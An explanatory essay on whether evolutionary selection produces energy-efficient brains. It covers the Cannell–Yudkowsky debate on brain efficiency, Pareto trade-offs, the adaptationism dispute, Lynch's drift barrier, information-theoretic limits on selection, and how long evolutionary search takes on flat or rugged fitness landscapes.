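# Evolutionary search and efficient intelligence under limits of size and energy

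## The claim and the ideas it rests on

The human brain perceives, remembers, learns and moves a body on about 20 watts of power, which Wang (2026), in *How does the brain do more with less energy?*, contrasts with the enormous energy demands of artificial intelligence. Darwinian evolution produced the brain without a plan or a theory of computation. Engineers have both, but *Brain-inspired energy efficient technologies for next-generation artificial intelligence* ranks brains as by far the most energy-efficient computing devices known and reports that the largest supercomputer draws more than a million times as much power as a brain.

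Some people explain the brain's efficiency by the conditions under which it evolved. An animal has to carry its brain around and feed it. The human brain makes up about 2% of body mass but takes 20–25% of the body's energy intake, according to *The Natural Science Underlying Big History*, so a wasteful brain would require considerably more food. On this view, hundreds of millions of years of selection under that pressure should have removed most of the waste and left brains close to the best design that physics allows. By the same reasoning, a similar search on computers, under similar limits of size and energy, should find artificial minds that are just as efficient.

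### Selection as a search procedure

Selection acts on a population when its members differ, offspring resemble their parents, and some of the differences affect how many offspring an individual leaves. For example, fish may vary slightly in the thickness of their axons, the long fibres along which nerve cells send signals. Thinner axons use less energy. If fish with thinner axons leave 1% more young on average, and the young inherit the trait, thin axons become more common with each generation. Mutation supplies new variants, some thinner still, and the cycle repeats without any foresight.

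Biologists call an individual's expected reproductive success its fitness. A programmer can imitate evolution by copying circuits or programs with random changes, scoring each copy, discarding the low scorers, and repeating the process. Fitness then means the score used to decide which candidates to keep. A programmer who wants energy-efficient circuits can subtract energy use from this score directly. In nature, energy use affects fitness only through its effect on offspring, so a fish that uses twice as much energy as another is still fitter if it tends to raise more young.

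Such a search is usually pictured as moving across a fitness landscape, which assigns a fitness to every possible design and treats designs one mutation apart as neighbours. Suppose a circuit has two parts, each of which comes in an old and a new version. With both parts old, it scores 10. Changing either part alone lowers the score to 9, and changing both raises it to 12. The all-old circuit is a local peak, meaning that no single mutation improves it even though a better design exists. The all-new circuit is the global optimum, the best design on the landscape, but a search that starts from the all-old circuit and changes one part at a time must pass through a design that scores 9 to reach it.

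Real organisms face a version of this on a large scale. Engineers who reach the limits of one kind of transistor can design another, but evolution has to work with parts that are half a billion years old. In Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence*, the neurobiologist Heinrich Reichert compares this to building a battleship out of modified aeroplane parts.

Most of today's artificial neural networks are trained by a different procedure, gradient descent. A network's behaviour depends on its parameters, which are numbers, often billions of them. A training program measures the network's error on examples, and backpropagation then calculates the slope for each parameter, which is how much the error would rise or fall if that parameter changed slightly. Gradient descent changes all the parameters together in the direction that lowers the error fastest, by subtracting from each one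 its slope times a small step size. One such calculation on a billion-parameter network yields a billion slopes, whereas a search that mutates and scores networks gets a single number for each variant it tries.

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2021) estimates that the discovery of gradient descent put the least computationally demanding known route to a human-level mind ten orders of magnitude (factors of ten) below the computation needed to repeat evolutionary history. Gradient descent is still a local method, so it can stall where every small change increases the error, and it is not generally guaranteed to find the global optimum.

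### Trade-offs and the Pareto frontier

A landscape has a single highest point only if a single number measures how good a design is. Brains have to be fast and use little energy, but these goals conflict. Doubling the width of an axon doubles the energy it uses but speeds up its signals by only about 40%, according to the physicist Vijay Balasubramanian in Scientific American. At that rate, quadrupling the width quadruples the energy but only about doubles the speed.

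None of these axons beats another on both speed and energy use. If no other design does either, they lie on the Pareto frontier, the set of designs that cannot be improved in one respect without getting worse in another. An axon that used 4 units of energy to reach a speed of only 1.4 would be off the frontier, because the axon of double width reaches the same speed with half the energy. Strictly speaking, only a gap like this counts as waste, so the thick, fast axon isn't wasteful even though it uses a lot of energy.

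A frontier also applies only to a particular set of materials, so a nerve can be as good as nerves get and still be much slower than a copper wire. Myelin, the fatty insulation around many axons, lets signals travel faster, so animals that have it can reach combinations of speed and cost that bare axons cannot. In the essay *Brain Efficiency*, Jacob Cannell, a programmer who writes about neuroscience and deep learning, gives the top speed of an axon as about 100 metres per second. He puts signals in a computer's wires at roughly half the speed of light, about a million times faster.

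### What "efficient" can mean

Speed and energy are only two of the quantities at stake. Cannell separates several kinds of efficiency, and arguments about the brain often slide from one to another:

- Energy per operation, in joules for one elementary step, such as a synapse (the junction between two nerve cells) responding to one incoming pulse.
- Volume, or how much computing fits into a cubic millimetre.
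- Delay, the time from question to answer. People need between a tenth of a second and a second to recognise what is in a picture.
- Data, the amount of experience needed to learn a skill. Cannell estimates that a Go professional plays about 40,000 games in ten years of training, while DeepMind's program AlphaGo needed about 400,000 to reach champion level. Its successor AlphaZero got there on roughly 40,000, though it examined far more imagined positions per move than a person does.
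- Quality of the learned software, meaning how well the procedures that a system has picked up suit the task in hand.

Cannell's analysis also covers the size and depth of the circuits that handle basic tasks such as early vision, but it leaves out the learned software. That is a large omission, because the energy a task takes is the energy per operation multiplied by the number of operations. In an example from Yudkowsky, a person adds 16,986 and 11,398 in their head. This occupies a great many synapses for several seconds, however little energy each one uses, while a pocket calculator does the sum almost at once with a small circuit. Cannell concedes that for recent, artificial tasks such as multiplying large numbers, the case that brain circuits are inefficient is quite strong.

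Which system performs better can depend entirely on the measure. A reader replying to Cannell's later essay *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* compared birds with jet planes. Birds may use fewer calories per mile flown, but jets are much faster and carry far more passengers. Another reader objected that even if brains were perfectly efficient, someone could build an artificial one the size of a factory and pay the electricity bill. That seems right. A limit on efficiency sets the minimum energy that a given amount of intelligence requires, but it doesn't prevent someone with enough power stations from supplying that energy.

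### Three versions of the claim

With these distinctions in place, the idea that evolution leads to efficient minds splits into three claims of very different strength.

- The strong claim: evolution approaches the most efficient intelligence that physics permits in any material.
- The middle claim: evolution has brought brains near the best design possible for their own materials, size and power.
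- The weak claim: selection under a cost limit reliably finds good, economical designs, without reaching an optimum.

A single machine could refute the strong claim by learning and reasoning as well as a brain in the same volume with clearly less energy. The counterexample might also come from theoretical physics. Energy use is usually compared with the Landauer limit, the minimum heat released when one bit of information is erased, which is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at body temperature. A computer that never erased anything could in principle use less than that per operation. So even if a brain operated exactly at the Landauer limit, defenders of the strong claim would still need an argument that no other kind of machine could avoid the limit.

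Testing the middle claim takes more biology. It requires calculating the best that nerve cells and blood vessels could do inside a skull on 20 watts, then comparing the result with real brains. Close agreement would support the claim, particularly where the calculation came before the measurement. A rearrangement of the same parts that did the same work with half the energy would be evidence against it.

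Convergence between distant species is more ambiguous evidence. The neurobiologist Gerhard Roth told Scientific American that honeybees, octopuses, crows and intelligent mammals all have the same basic circuit arrangement for vision, smell, navigation and memory of events. The magazine suggests that life may have arrived at an optimal neural blueprint. But lineages that start from similar parts can also reach the same local optimum and stay there, and the magazine's description of the blueprint as evolutionarily entrenched fits that explanation just as well.

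The most direct evidence about the weak claim comes from computer experiments. An experimenter can penalize designs for every connection they use, run the search a hundred times and count how often efficient designs evolve. Frequent failures would count against the claim, as would evolved designs that a competent engineer could easily beat. The human brain alone is weak evidence, since one success doesn't show how often such searches fail.

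Of the participants in the recent debate, Cannell comes closest to holding the strong claim. *Brain Efficiency* concludes that the brain is about as efficient as any conventional learning machine can be, given 10 watts of power, a radius of 10 centimetres and a human lifetime of experience. "Conventional" excludes exotic hardware such as quantum computers and machines that compute without erasing information. Cannell's position therefore falls between the strong and middle claims, because it covers silicon as well as nerve cells but leaves out some of what physics permits. In *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, Cannell makes a stronger claim about living cells, that they are already Pareto-optimal in their use of energy.

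Yudkowsky thinks biology is "simply not that efficient", and estimates that the brain's computation is "something like half a million times less efficient than the ...". His reason is that a nerve cell must pump thousands of ions in and out of each stretch of fibre before it can fire again. He accepts that evolution can do much better on an old and central part such as ATP synthase, the enzyme that makes the cell's chemical fuel, which may be close to 100% efficient. General intelligence is far younger, and he does not expect the brain's software to reach even 1% of the theoretical maximum.

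A newer estimate is at the opposite extreme. Jinxuan Ma and Wanlin Guo, in *Highly energy-efficient information-handling dynamics of the brain*, model the brain as interconnected spheres of nerve cells and calculate a Landauer limit of 2.37 watts for the whole brain. They estimate that the brain actually spends about 3 watts on computing and communication, which makes it 79% efficient, and they conclude that evolution has brought it almost to its limit.

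The two figures, 79% and one part in half a million, differ by a factor of about 400,000. Errors in measuring the brain's power consumption are far too small to explain this gap, so it must come mostly from how each side counts the information that the brain handles. Ma and Guo used the maximum estimate from their model, which raises the theoretical minimum and so makes the brain look more efficient. They describe the result as only a rough reference.

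Cannell and Yudkowsky argue over how close brains are to practical limits because the answer affects forecasts about AI. Cannell reasons that if brains fall six orders of magnitude short of those limits, chips could keep improving by about that much after matching the brain. If brains are already near the limits, a machine that matches one would have little room left to improve.

### The dispute over optimality in biology

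Biologists argued about assuming optimality long before anyone connected the question to computer chips. *The spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian paradigm* (1979), by the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould and the geneticist Richard Lewontin, framed the debate. Spandrels are the tapering spaces left over where arches meet beneath a dome. They are a by-product of the arches, but the mosaics in those of the Venetian basilica of San Marco fit so well that a visitor might think the architect had made the spaces to hold them. Gould and Lewontin thought their colleagues made the same mistake about organisms when they divided an animal into separate traits and made up an adaptive story for each one. They argued that when a trait looked less than ideal, biologists attributed this to a trade-off with some other trait and so treated the imperfection as another adaptation, which meant that no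 observation could count against the idea that selection optimises.

Gould and Lewontin's target is called adaptationism. *Optimality Modeling in a Suboptimal World* defines it roughly as the view that selection is the only important influence on evolutionary change and that traits therefore typically reach their optimal values. The paper also distinguishes this view from the use of optimality models, and the best-known reply to Gould and Lewontin depends on that distinction. In that reply, published in 1990, Geoffrey Parker and John Maynard Smith, who had both built many such models, argued that biologists use them to test ideas about constraints and never meant them to demonstrate that selection produces optimal solutions.

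The biologist lists the options open to an animal, picks the quantity that selection should maximise, writes down the trade-offs, calculates the best option and then measures what the animal does. The chapter 20 notes of an evolution textbook give the dung fly as the example. A male that mates for longer fertilises more of the female's eggs, with diminishing returns, but loses time that he could spend finding another female. A modeller can use those two facts to calculate when the male should leave, and then time real matings to check. A mismatch suggests that the modeller has missed a constraint or misjudged a trade-off.

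This is a good defence of the models, but it supports the middle claim less well, because a modeller who answers every mismatch by adding a constraint never tests optimality itself. Orzack and Sober (1994), in *Optimality models & the test of adaptationism*, point out that the approach rests on a prior belief that selection will overcome any genetic or developmental constraint on an important trait. They wanted to make that belief testable by asking how accurately models that contain only selection predict real traits.

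The brain runs about a million times slower than a digital computer, which Cannell attributes to its small energy budget. Gould and Lewontin criticised this kind of explanation, which treats an apparent flaw as a trade-off. In its favour, Cannell's version includes arithmetic that could turn out wrong. Cannell calculates that a brain-like machine that needs 10 watts at the brain's own speed would need about 10 kilowatts to run a thousand times faster, and would have to get rid of the heat. A critic can check that figure or look for a design that needs less power. Cannell offers no such calculation for the brain's learned software.

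## How selection improves a design and where improvement stops

The biologists who argued over optimality wanted to know how close selection brings a trait to its best value. Biologists can answer part of this question with population genetics, the mathematical study of how gene frequencies change, by calculating how small an improvement selection can keep. The calculation starts with one mutation in one animal.

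### The fate of a single mutation

Suppose a fish hatches with a mutation that thins its axons and raises its expected number of surviving young by 1%, an advantage geneticists write as s = 0.01. In a population of constant size, a copy of a gene leaves an average of one copy in the next generation, while the new mutation leaves an average of 1.01. But the mutation can still be lost by chance, for example if a heron eats the fish before it breeds. If the number of copies follows a Poisson distribution, the usual pattern for counts of independent chance events, the mutation has a 36% chance of leaving none.

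The few copies that survive face similar risks in the next generation. Let p be the chance that the mutation never dies out. It dies out only if every copy it leaves eventually does, so if the number of copies follows a Poisson distribution, 1 − p = e^(−(1+s)p). When s is small, the solution is p ≈ 2s. The fish's mutation therefore has about a 2% chance of spreading, so a mutation this good would have to arise about 50 times, on average, before one took hold. Once a mutation is common, luck matters much less and its further rise is close to deterministic, as *Fixation probability of a beneficial mutation conferring decreased generation time* explains. With 200 copies, the chance of losing them all is about 0.98²⁰⁰, or just under 2%.

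A mutation reaches fixation when it has spread to every member of the population. Geneticists call the 2s rule for the probability of fixation Haldane's formula, after J. B. S. Haldane. *Haldane's formula in Cannings models* gives a more general version, 2s/ρ², where ρ² is the variance in the number of offspring. If a few individuals produce most of the young, the variance is high and good mutations disappear even more often.

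### The drift barrier

The 2s rule fails for very small advantages, because even a mutation with no effect on fitness (a neutral mutation) sometimes takes over through random changes in gene frequency, called drift. Most animals are diploid, meaning that each has two copies of nearly every gene, so a population of N such animals has 2N copies of a gene. Eventually all the living copies will descend from just one of these. A new neutral mutation is as likely as any other copy to be that ancestor, so its chance of fixation is 1 in 2N.

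The geneticist Motoo Kimura found a formula that covers selection and drift together. If one copy of a mutation gives an advantage of s and two copies give twice that, its chance of fixation is

(1 − e^(−2sNe/N)) / (1 − e^(−4Nes))

Ne is the effective population size, the size of an idealised population in which chance changes gene frequencies as much as in the real one. In *The rights and wrongs of rescaling in population genetics simulations*, Johri, Pouyet and Charlesworth (2026) define s in the same formula as the advantage of having two copies, so the probability is about s instead of 2s.

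When 4Nes is large, the denominator is close to 1 and the formula reduces to Haldane's rule, provided that Ne and N are equal. When 4Nes is far below 1, the result is almost exactly 1/(2N), the same as for a neutral mutation. The transition occurs around s = 1/(2Ne), a threshold that Michael Lynch, an evolutionary biologist at Arizona State University, calls the drift barrier. For organisms with a single set of genes, such as bacteria, the threshold is 1/Ne.

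Effective population size (Ne) is usually far smaller than the number of individuals alive. One reason is linkage. Genes on the same chromosome tend to be inherited together, so a useful mutation can disappear because it is next to a harmful one. This limits Ne even in bacteria, despite their enormous populations. *Phylogenetic divergence of cell biological features* (Lynch, 2018) gives a range from about 100,000 in multicellular species to about a billion in bacteria. Geneticists estimate these figures from neutral stretches of DNA, where the proportion of sites that differ between two copies should be about 4Ne times the mutation rate. If two copies differ at one site in a thousand and the mutation rate is 10⁻⁸ per site, Ne is 25,000. A common round figure for humans is 10,000.

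### An illustrative calculation for the brain

As an illustration, suppose that the brain uses 20% of the body's energy, that fitness rises in proportion to the energy saved (an animal that needs 1% less energy leaves 1% more young), and that Ne is 10,000. The drift barrier is then s = 0.00005. A mutation that saves 0.1% of the brain's energy saves 0.02% of the body's, so s = 0.0002, four times the barrier. A mutation that saves 0.01% of the brain's energy has s = 0.00002, below the barrier. Kimura's formula gives the chance that each mutation spreads through the whole population, and the chance for mutations that waste the same amounts.

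| Change in brain energy | s | Fixation of a saving, relative to a neutral mutation | Fixation of an equal waste, relative to a neutral mutation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.0002 | 8 times as often | 0.003 times as often |
| 0.025% | 0.00005 | 2.3 times as often | 0.31 times as often |
| 0.01% | 0.00002 | 1.5 times as often | 0.65 times as often |

Selection almost completely blocks a mutation that wastes 0.1%, but one that wastes only 0.01% spreads nearly two-thirds as often as a mutation that has no effect.

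A thousand losses of this kind, each raising the brain's energy consumption by 0.01%, would together raise it by about 10.5%, or roughly 2 watts in a 20-watt brain. A single mutation that raised consumption this much would be about 400 times over the barrier and would have almost no chance of spreading. But selection can't remove the thousand small losses together, and each one is too small for it to remove separately.

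A microbe with an Ne of 10⁸ and a single set of genes has a drift barrier of 10⁻⁸. The same s of 0.00002 is 2,000 times that barrier, so selection would remove all thousand losses.

This result depends heavily on the assumption that fitness tracks energy one for one. When an animal has plenty of food, a small saving improves fitness less, so the barrier sits at a larger loss. Famine has the opposite effect. The location of the waste also matters. Every cell relies on ATP synthase, so a 0.01% loss there wastes 0.01% of the whole body's energy, which gives s = 0.0001, twice the barrier. The same proportional loss confined to the brain falls below the barrier. This fits Yudkowsky's expectation that evolution has optimized the cell's old, central machinery much better than it has optimized general intelligence.

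In *Evolutionary scaling of maximum growth rate with organism size*, Lynch, Trickovic and Kempes (2022) use biochemistry to calculate how much one useless base, or letter, added to a cell's DNA lowers fitness. Adding the base takes about 100 molecules of ATP, the cell's fuel, while building a small bacterium takes about 10¹⁰. The extra base therefore lowers fitness by about 10⁻⁸, which is just strong enough for selection to act on in a bacterium with an effective population size (Ne) of 10⁸. A typical cell in a multicellular species is about a thousand times larger, so the same base lowers fitness by only about 10⁻¹¹. With an Ne of a million, a useless insertion has to exceed 10,000 bases before selection can act against it because of its energy use alone.

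### Mutation bias

Even below the barrier, savings fix somewhat more often than equal losses. Whether the design slowly moves towards the optimum also depends on how often each kind of mutation arises. There are usually more ways to spoil a working part than to improve it, an imbalance called mutation bias.

To continue the illustration, suppose that 1,000 sites in the genome each come in a thrifty and a wasteful version, and that the difference at each site is 0.01% of brain energy. If mutations in both directions are equally common, theory predicts that over the long run a site will be thrifty e^(4Nes) times as often as it is wasteful, which here is 2.2 times. About 310 of the sites will then be wasteful at any moment, and the brain will use about 3% more energy than it needs to. If mutations to the wasteful version are ten times as common, about 820 sites will be wasteful and the excess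 rises to about 8.5%. If the difference at each site were 0.1% instead, only three or so would be wasteful even with the tenfold bias, and the excess would be about 0.3%.

In this example the population can reach the perfect brain but doesn't stay there. Every thrifty version exists, and no trade-off or fitness valley stands in the way. Mutation bias and drift together therefore explain imperfection without the trade-offs that Gould and Lewontin distrusted. This explanation also predicts that imperfections should be worse in species with a small Ne.

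Lynch and Menor (2025), in *The divergence of mean phenotypes under persistent Gaussian selection*, studied the effect with computer simulations. Each simulated organism had a block of 10 to 10,000 linked sites, each with two possible versions, and its fitness fell off in a bell curve on either side of a best trait value. Under constant conditions, a population's average trait wandered indefinitely within a range instead of settling at one value. The range was wider in smaller populations.

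With no mutation bias and the best value exactly in the middle of the possible range, the average trait wandered equally to both sides of the optimum. With bias, it could stay on one side nearly all the time. Moving the optimum to the end of the range, so that every site had to be in its better version, increased the average distance from the optimum by up to a hundredfold, with or without bias. This case most resembles energy efficiency, where a mutation that saves energy and has no other drawback is always an improvement. Linkage made the deviations worse, in extreme cases reducing the population size that governed the average trait to a thousandth of the number of individuals.

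Lynch and Menor also ran a version with a few sites of large effect, ten times as many with a tenth of the effect, and a hundred times as many with a hundredth of the effect. Each tenfold increase in population size brought roughly one more of these classes under the control of selection. If real traits are like this, selection gets finer details right as populations grow, and there is no one population size at which a design becomes good.

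### Evidence from living species

The mutation rate itself is the best-known test. Most mutations that have any effect do harm, so selection should favour accurate copying of DNA. But a gene variant that causes slightly more errors does only slight harm in each generation, and in a small population it can spread by drift. Lynch's theory therefore predicts higher mutation rates where Ne is lower. Weinreich, Sgouros and colleagues (2026), in *Wanted*, report that mutation rates across cellular life fit this pattern with an r² of about 0.8, meaning a line fitted to population size accounts for about 80% of the variation. Vertebrates' mutation rates per base per generation are roughly 100 to 1,000 times those of single-celled eukaryotes (organisms such as yeast, whose cells have a nucleus).

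The pattern is less convincing within the animal kingdom. de Manuel, Przeworski and colleagues (2026), in *What sets the mutation rate of a cell type*, collected estimates from sequenced families and found that rates per generation all lie within roughly one order of magnitude, between about 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸ per base, although generation times vary a thousandfold. They doubt that the drift barrier explains the variation among mammals, or perhaps even among vertebrates, whose effective population sizes don't differ very much. They discuss two other ideas:

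- Accuracy may be expensive. If better proofreading costs more than it saves, the best mutation rate is above zero, and species may be sitting at that optimum instead of being stuck short of it.
- Long lives may offset small populations. A variant that adds errors every year does more damage per generation in a long-lived species, so selection acts on it more strongly, and this could roughly cancel the extra drift.

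Liu and Zhang also challenged the drift-barrier hypothesis in 2021, arguing from yeast strains built in the laboratory that selection holds the mutation rate at an intermediate value. Lynch and Menor reply that showing a better mutant can exist doesn't refute a drift barrier, since the question is whether selection could have spread that mutant in nature. That is a fair point, but it makes the hypothesis harder to test. Weinreich and colleagues add that a population far from its optimum can benefit from extra mutations. In their model, selection may then favour higher mutation rates above some critical population size, the reverse of the usual trend.

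Lynch, Trickovic and Kempes compiled maximum growth rates for 934 kinds of organism, whose body masses span nearly 20 orders of magnitude. Among eukaryotes that eat other organisms or organic matter, a tenfold increase in body mass lowers the maximum growth rate by about 37%. The usual explanations are physical, such as the difficulty of supplying a large body through its surface or a branching network, but they predict a larger drop of 44% to 54%. Lynch and colleagues propose instead that larger organisms have smaller effective populations and so accumulate more mutations that each slow growth a little.

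Body size correlates with so many other things that this trend is weak evidence by itself. A better comparison holds size constant. Ciliates, a group of single-celled predators and grazers that includes *Paramecium*, grow on average nearly ten times as fast as amoebae and most other single-celled hunters of the same mass. Their known effective population sizes (Ne) are between 90 and 280 million, the highest of any eukaryotes measured and about ten times those of yeasts or amoebae. This is what we would expect from the drift barrier, although it rests on Ne estimates for only a handful of species. Bacteria also fit the pattern. The fastest grow about as fast as their protein-making machinery allows, whereas the smallest eukaryotic cells reach only about half of their own limit.

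Lynch and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the argument. In the smallest eukaryotes, mutations below the barrier have such small effects that it would take about 5 million of them to slow growth by 37%, if each slowed growth only as much as it reduced fitness. That is around half of all the DNA sites in such a cell. Fewer than 500,000 would be enough if some mutations affect growth at least ten times as much as they affect fitness, which is possible but unproven. The theory also cannot yet predict how steep the decline should be. Lynch and Menor add that the Ne geneticists infer from DNA diversity can be quite different from the Ne that governs a trait's average value.

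The drift barrier must exist, because it follows from the arithmetic of finite populations, but how much waste it leaves in a given organ is much less certain. Animals with large brains tend to be large and long-lived, with a small effective population size (Ne), so their designs are unlikely to be perfect in every detail. The middle claim can still hold if "near the best" allows for losses of several per cent, or perhaps more. Drift gives no reason to expect that many factor-of-two savings remain available from a single mutation.

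### How fast selection can put information into a genome

Selection is also limited in speed. In *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution*, Kimura (1961) treated evolution as a process that writes information into DNA. He defined the amount of information as the negative logarithm of the probability that the same result would arise by chance, measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. DNA has four bases, so a site that must hold one particular base carries 2 bits, and 100 such sites carry 200.

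Selection can add information only by letting some individuals reproduce more than others, which suggests a limit on how fast it can do so. *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, an essay on an online forum, gives the example of two parents with 16 children, of whom only two survive to breed. Picking one in eight amounts to 3 bits of selection, which the essay takes as the most that evolution could gain in a generation. Kimura's analysis likewise tied the rate of gain to the cost of selection.

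The physicist David MacKay found that sex raises this limit considerably. In his model, a population gains at most about 1 bit per generation if variation comes from mutation alone. Recombination, the reshuffling of parents' genes in their offspring, raises this to the order of √G bits, where G is the size of the genome. This happens because siblings each get a random mixture of their parents' genes, so the number of good versions they inherit varies by roughly √G. If only the better half of them breed, the average rises by a similar amount. With a million sites under selection, that is on the order of 1,000 improvements in one generation. *On Non-Random Mating, Adaptive Evolution, and Information Theory* places this result in a line of work from Kimura to the present.

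Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, proved a more general bound. They measure information by how far selection shifts the likely states of a population from those that mutation and drift alone would produce. This information can grow by at most k × N × C per generation, where N is the population size. The factor k is 1 for asexual species and 2 for sexual ones in which selection acts on both parents. C measures how unequally individuals reproduce, in bits. It is 0 if all have the same expected number of offspring, and 1 if half the population produces all of the next generation.

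For a population of human size, Hledík and colleagues assume an effective size of 10,000, k = 2 and a modest C of 0.03, which gives a ceiling of 600 bits per generation. Over a million generations this adds up to 6 × 10⁸ bits, about a tenth of the maximum the human genome could hold. They think it unlikely that evolution went this fast, because some selection was probably strong and therefore wasteful, and because changing conditions can undo earlier gains.

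Strong selection gains less information per unit of cost than weak selection. In a population of 100 asexual organisms where one has a useful mutation, the quickest way to fix the mutation is to let only that organism reproduce. This turns a 1% chance of fixation into a certainty, a gain of 6.6 bits, but the cost C is also 6.6 bits, so each unit of cost yields one bit. A very slight advantage changes the odds of eventual fixation only a little, but the cost is so low that each unit can yield up to 100 bits, or up to N bits in a population of N. The older limits rest on the assumption that selection works as in the first case.

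The same holds for keeping information already in a genome. Hledík and colleagues simulated 40 organisms with 1,000 freely recombining genes, each under selection so weak that drift largely determined what happened to it. The ratio of selection to drift was the same as for the 0.01% saving in the brain illustration. Each gene held only about 0.09 bits, but together they held 88, and the overall trait stayed far from where chance alone would have put it. So the drift barrier limits how accurately selection can set each small detail, but selection can still shift a trait a long way by acting on many sites at once. Selection is less effective without recombination. The computer scientist Chris Watkins has shown that an asexual population can maintain only on the order of ln(N)/μ bits, where μ is the mutation rate per site, however strong the selection.

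The 600 bits also have to cover everything else that affects survival, including disease resistance, digestion and mating behaviour, so only some of them can go towards neurons that use less energy. The figure is an upper limit, and a population may fall far short of it. If the population is stuck on a local peak, or the mutation it needs hasn't yet arisen, it may gain almost nothing for a very long time, however unequally its members breed.

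## How long evolutionary search takes

The shape of the fitness landscape determines whether a population gets stuck and how long it waits for a useful mutation. That shape comes from how mutations alter one another's effects.

### When mutations interact

Suppose a fish has a fitness of 100 and two mutations are possible. One thins its axons, which saves energy and raises its fitness to 102. The other removes some of its ion channels, the pores in an axon's membrane that produce its signals. This also saves energy and raises fitness to 101. If the fish has both mutations, its thin axons have too few channels to signal reliably, and its fitness drops to 95.

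Epistasis occurs when the effect of a mutation depends on which other genes an organism has. If the fish with both mutations had scored 102.5, the two savings would have added up to less than expected, but each would still have been worth having. Because that fish scores 95 instead, each mutation is helpful on its own but harmful when the other is present. This switch from helpful to harmful is called sign epistasis, or reciprocal sign epistasis when each mutation has this effect on the other, as it does here. The fish's landscape now has two local peaks, at 102 and 101, and a population that happens to lose the channels first gets stuck at 101.

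Biologists usually call a landscape rugged if it has many local peaks. Srivastava, Bank and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution as fitness landscape navigation*, review what theory and experiment have established about such landscapes. If no mutation is neutral, a landscape with more than one peak must contain reciprocal sign epistasis. A landscape with reciprocal sign epistasis can still have only one peak, because a third gene can provide a detour. Kaznatcheev (2013), in *Complexity of evolutionary equilibria in static fitness landscapes*, gives an example in which a population gains a third mutation, makes the change that had been blocked, and then loses the third mutation, with fitness rising at every step.

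The standard way to study ruggedness is the NK model, which the biologist Stuart Kauffman and colleagues developed in the 1980s. An organism has N genes, and each gene adds an amount to fitness that depends on its own version and on the versions of K other genes. Modellers usually draw these amounts at random. When K is 0, each gene has a best version regardless of the other genes, so there is one peak and a population can climb to it in at most N steps. When K is N − 1, changing any gene redraws every contribution, so neighbouring designs have unrelated fitnesses. A design is a peak if it is fitter than all N of its neighbours, which has probability 1/(N + 1). With 20 genes in two versions each, there are about 50,000 peaks among roughly a million designs.

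### Searching a flat landscape

A population can also fail to adapt because selection has no fitness differences to act on. Many DNA sequences do nothing useful, and selection can't favor one useless sequence over another.

Chatterjee, Pavlogiannis and colleagues (2014), in *The Time Scale of Evolutionary Innovation*, asked how long a population would take to discover a new function under these conditions, and in particular how that time grows with sequence length. Computer scientists distinguish sharply between polynomial and exponential growth. If the time grows polynomially, say as the square of the length, a sequence ten times as long takes 100 times as long to find. If it grows exponentially, say by doubling with each added letter, going from 100 letters to 1,000 multiplies the time by about 10²⁷¹.

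In the basic model, an asexual population carries a sequence of L letters, and mutations arise and spread or disappear one at a time. The population succeeds once its sequence differs from an ideal sequence in no more than a fraction c of its positions. Outside this target, all sequences are equally fit, so the population drifts at random. Chatterjee and colleagues proved that the expected time to reach the target is polynomial in L if c is at least 3/4, and exponential in L if c is smaller.

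The threshold is 3/4 because DNA has four letters. A random sequence therefore differs from the ideal at about three quarters of its positions, and drift pulls every sequence towards that average. Suppose a sequence of 1,000 letters has 500 errors, meaning positions where it differs from the ideal. Each letter can mutate into three others, so there are 3,000 possible mutations. Of these, 500 correct an error, 1,000 replace one wrong letter with another, and 1,500 change a right letter to a wrong one. The next change in the population's number of errors is therefore three times as likely to be an increase as a decrease. With only 100 errors, an increase is 27 times as likely. The odds are even at 750 errors, so a population can easily drift that close to the ideal, but getting much closer takes a long and unlikely series of corrections.

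Chatterjee and colleagues calculated the expected number of generations for targets of three widths, extrapolating from shorter sequences for the two narrower ones:

| Length of sequence | Target: up to 1/3 of letters wrong | Up to 1/2 wrong | Up to 3/4 wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 letters | 1.0 × 10¹⁸ | 7.4 × 10⁷ | 183 |
| 1,000 letters | 5.9 × 10¹⁷⁰ | 1.3 × 10⁶⁵ | 2,666 |

A typical bacterial gene has about 1,000 letters. Bacteria that divide every 20 to 30 minutes could have had at most about 10¹⁴ generations since life began, so a search that needs 10⁶⁵ generations would take far too long, even though sequences with half their letters wrong count as successes.

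Running many searches at once barely helps. In *Detailed proofs for “The time scale of evolutionary innovation”*, the supplement to the article, Chatterjee and colleagues consider 10²⁴ separate populations that each search for 10¹⁴ generations. Each has about a 1 in 10⁵¹ chance of finding the target, even when up to half the positions may be wrong, so the chance that any of them finds it is still about 1 in 10²⁷. Adding more targets at random isn't enough either. For targets of this width, the search takes at least about 2 × 10⁵⁴ generations divided by the number of targets, so 10²⁴ targets would still leave about 10³⁰ generations. Recombination shortens the search by at most a factor proportional to the length of the sequence, while the search time grows exponentially with that length.

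The average search time is exponential even when populations start next to the target, because most wander off and take an enormous time to come back. But a few reach the target before wandering off, which suggests that repeated starts from the same place could avoid the exponential time. Chatterjee and colleagues call this the regeneration process. Copying errors sometimes duplicate a whole gene, leaving one copy to do the old job and a spare that is free to change. If this keeps happening, each new spare gives evolution another start from the same place.

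Suppose that each attempt starts with a fresh copy that has 1,000 letters and is two mutations away from a new function. The chance that the next mutation is a correct one is at least 1 in 4,000, so the chance of two correct mutations in a row is at least 1 in 16 million. With 16 billion attempts, the probability that all of them fail is below e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. In general, when a copy of L letters starts k mutations away, a number of attempts proportional to L^(k+1) is enough. This number is polynomial in L but rises steeply with k. By the same arithmetic, the chance of reaching a function ten mutations away is about 1 in 10³⁶ per attempt.

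In *A critique of Chatterjee et al., The Time Scale of Evolutionary Innovation*, the evolutionary biologist Claus Wilke (2014) objects that assuming a flat landscape determines the answer in advance. On a perfectly smooth landscape with one peak, the search time grows only as the logarithm of the sequence length. For example, if selection keeps every correct letter and a quarter of the wrong ones become right in each round, a sequence with 1,000 errors will have about one left after 24 rounds. Wilke also calls the regeneration process a tautology, since it amounts to saying that evolution succeeds where the landscape allows it to. As evidence, Wilke cites bacteria and simulated organisms that have evolved sophisticated new functions within a few thousand generations, and an estimated 18 human genes that have arisen from non-coding DNA since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees.

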